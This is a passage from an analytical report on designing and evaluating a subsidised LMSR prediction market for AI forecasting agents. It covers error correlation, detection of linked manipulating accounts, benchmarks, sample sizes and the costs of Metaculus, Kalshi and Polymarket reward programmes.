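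The correlation between agents' errors is hard to measure on real forecasts because they share the luck of the outcome. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two agents that both correctly say 70% therefore have identical errors whatever happens, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this shared luck. The funder can partly get around the problem by comparing the correlations of different pairs of agents. Shared luck affects every pair, so a group whose correlations are far above the rest probably shares a model or a source.

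### Who is making the money?

A few accounts will probably earn most of the profits even in a healthy market. On Almanis, about 7% of traders visibly corrected prices, and the same share of the funder's 50 agents would be about four. It is a warning sign if the successful accounts are linked, for instance if they send each other money or always trade within seconds of one another.

The funder should look especially for pairs of accounts in which one's losses match the other's gains. Suppose an operator uses one account to move the price from a justified 50% down to 30%, and a second account to move it back. With b at $50, the first account loses $4.36 on average and the second gains the same amount. The operator makes nothing overall, but after ten such trades the second account has a profit of about $44 and looks like an expert whose trades other agents should follow.

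Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* limits any one participant to 10% of a week's rewards, partly to prevent coordinated trading. A similar cap on winnings would be a mistake in an LMSR, because an agent that had reached it would gain nothing by correcting another price, and an operator could avoid it by using more accounts. It is safer for the funder to delay withdrawals until it has checked for links between accounts.

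### Does the market beat an average?

The average of the sealed reports is a forecast the funder could have had without a market. If the closing prices are no more accurate than that average, trading has added nothing to the agents' separate opinions.

A plain average of all 50 may be too easy to beat. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined the forecasts of its best bots, choosing them by their scores on separate questions. Teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well, but teams of 30 or more were clearly worse. The funder should also compare its prices with the median report of the five or ten agents that did best in earlier batches.

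Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing that its Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. By the same scaling, the funder can use 200 questions to detect only a fairly large difference of about 0.026 or more, such as a fall in average squared error from 0.200 to 0.174. A smaller difference shouldn't persuade the funder to close or expand the market.

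A tie also wouldn't prove that the funder could keep the two-cent reports and drop the subsidy. Agents may have done the $1 reanalysis only because they hoped to trade on it. To test this, the funder could pick some questions at random and collect reports on them without opening a market.

### What real programmes paid

Programmes open to AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026 paid for different things, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Metaculus pays for accurate forecasts. Kalshi and Polymarket pay traders to keep offers in their order books for others to accept.

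| Programme | Amount | Basis for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | $50,000 for 297 scored questions, about $168 each | Accuracy |
| Metaculus MiniBench | $1,000 for about 60 questions, about $17 each | Accuracy |
| Kalshi liquidity rewards | $1 to $1,000 per market per day | Offers near the current price |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | More than $5 million, from $25 to $24,000 a game | Offers near the current price |
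| Polymarket US, late December 2025 | Up to $250,000 a week | Money spent on trades |

The funder's expected subsidy of about $15 for an ordinary question is close to what MiniBench pays. At the MiniBench rate, 200 questions would cost $3,333. The main tournament pays ten times as much per question and attracted 111 bots from outside Metaculus, which works out to about $450 in prizes per bot. Unlike a prize pool, which has a fixed cost, an LMSR costs nothing if the price never moves. Contestants can't build on one another's forecasts as traders can, but they don't have to risk a deposit.

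Liquidity rewards are a poor guide to the price of information, because a trader can earn them without knowing anything about the question. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* score an offer by its size and its distance from the middle of the market, even if that middle is completely wrong. If the maximum distance is three cents, an offer one cent away gets four-ninths of full credit and an offer two cents away gets one-ninth. Polymarket checks the order book at a random moment each minute, and Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* does so each second. Like a random closing time, this stops traders from posting offers only when they are scored.

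These rewards can still make manipulation more expensive. Polymarket lets anyone pay for extra rewards on a market, and in February 2026 someone put about $70,000 into rewards for a question on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. According to Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, pushing the price up by one cent then cost 7.8 times as much as before, and pushing it down by one cent cost 12.7 times as much. A $100,000 purchase of "yes" went from being possible 4.3% of the time to always being possible.

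An LMSR with a $70,000 reserve would be much shallower. If it opened at 3.5%, roughly the price at the time, a $100,000 purchase would move its price to 99%. But if the answer was "no", the sponsor would lose at most $744, whereas it would pay rewards whatever the answer was. An LMSR also keeps quoting prices, while traders can withdraw their offers when news arrives or the rewards stop.

Most of this money went to sports, but some went to questions about world events. In May 2026, 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026) listed rewards of $100 a day on whether the Iranian regime would fall by the end of the month, and $1,000 a day on a peace deal between the United States and Iran. Thirty days of the $100 reward would pay the expected subsidy on all 200 of the funder's original questions.

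Changing a closing rule can cost money too. Polymarket set aside up to $1 million in rewards to keep traders in its short-term cryptocurrency markets when it began settling those contracts on an average price in August 2026, according to the later version of its rewards page.

In Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, professional traders name the smallest reward they would accept for keeping a market liquid. The funder could similarly ask operators how large b would have to be for them to research a sample of questions. Operators would have a reason to exaggerate, so the funder should set b at $50 for the first batch and raise it only if the known-answer questions show that agents aren't doing the research.
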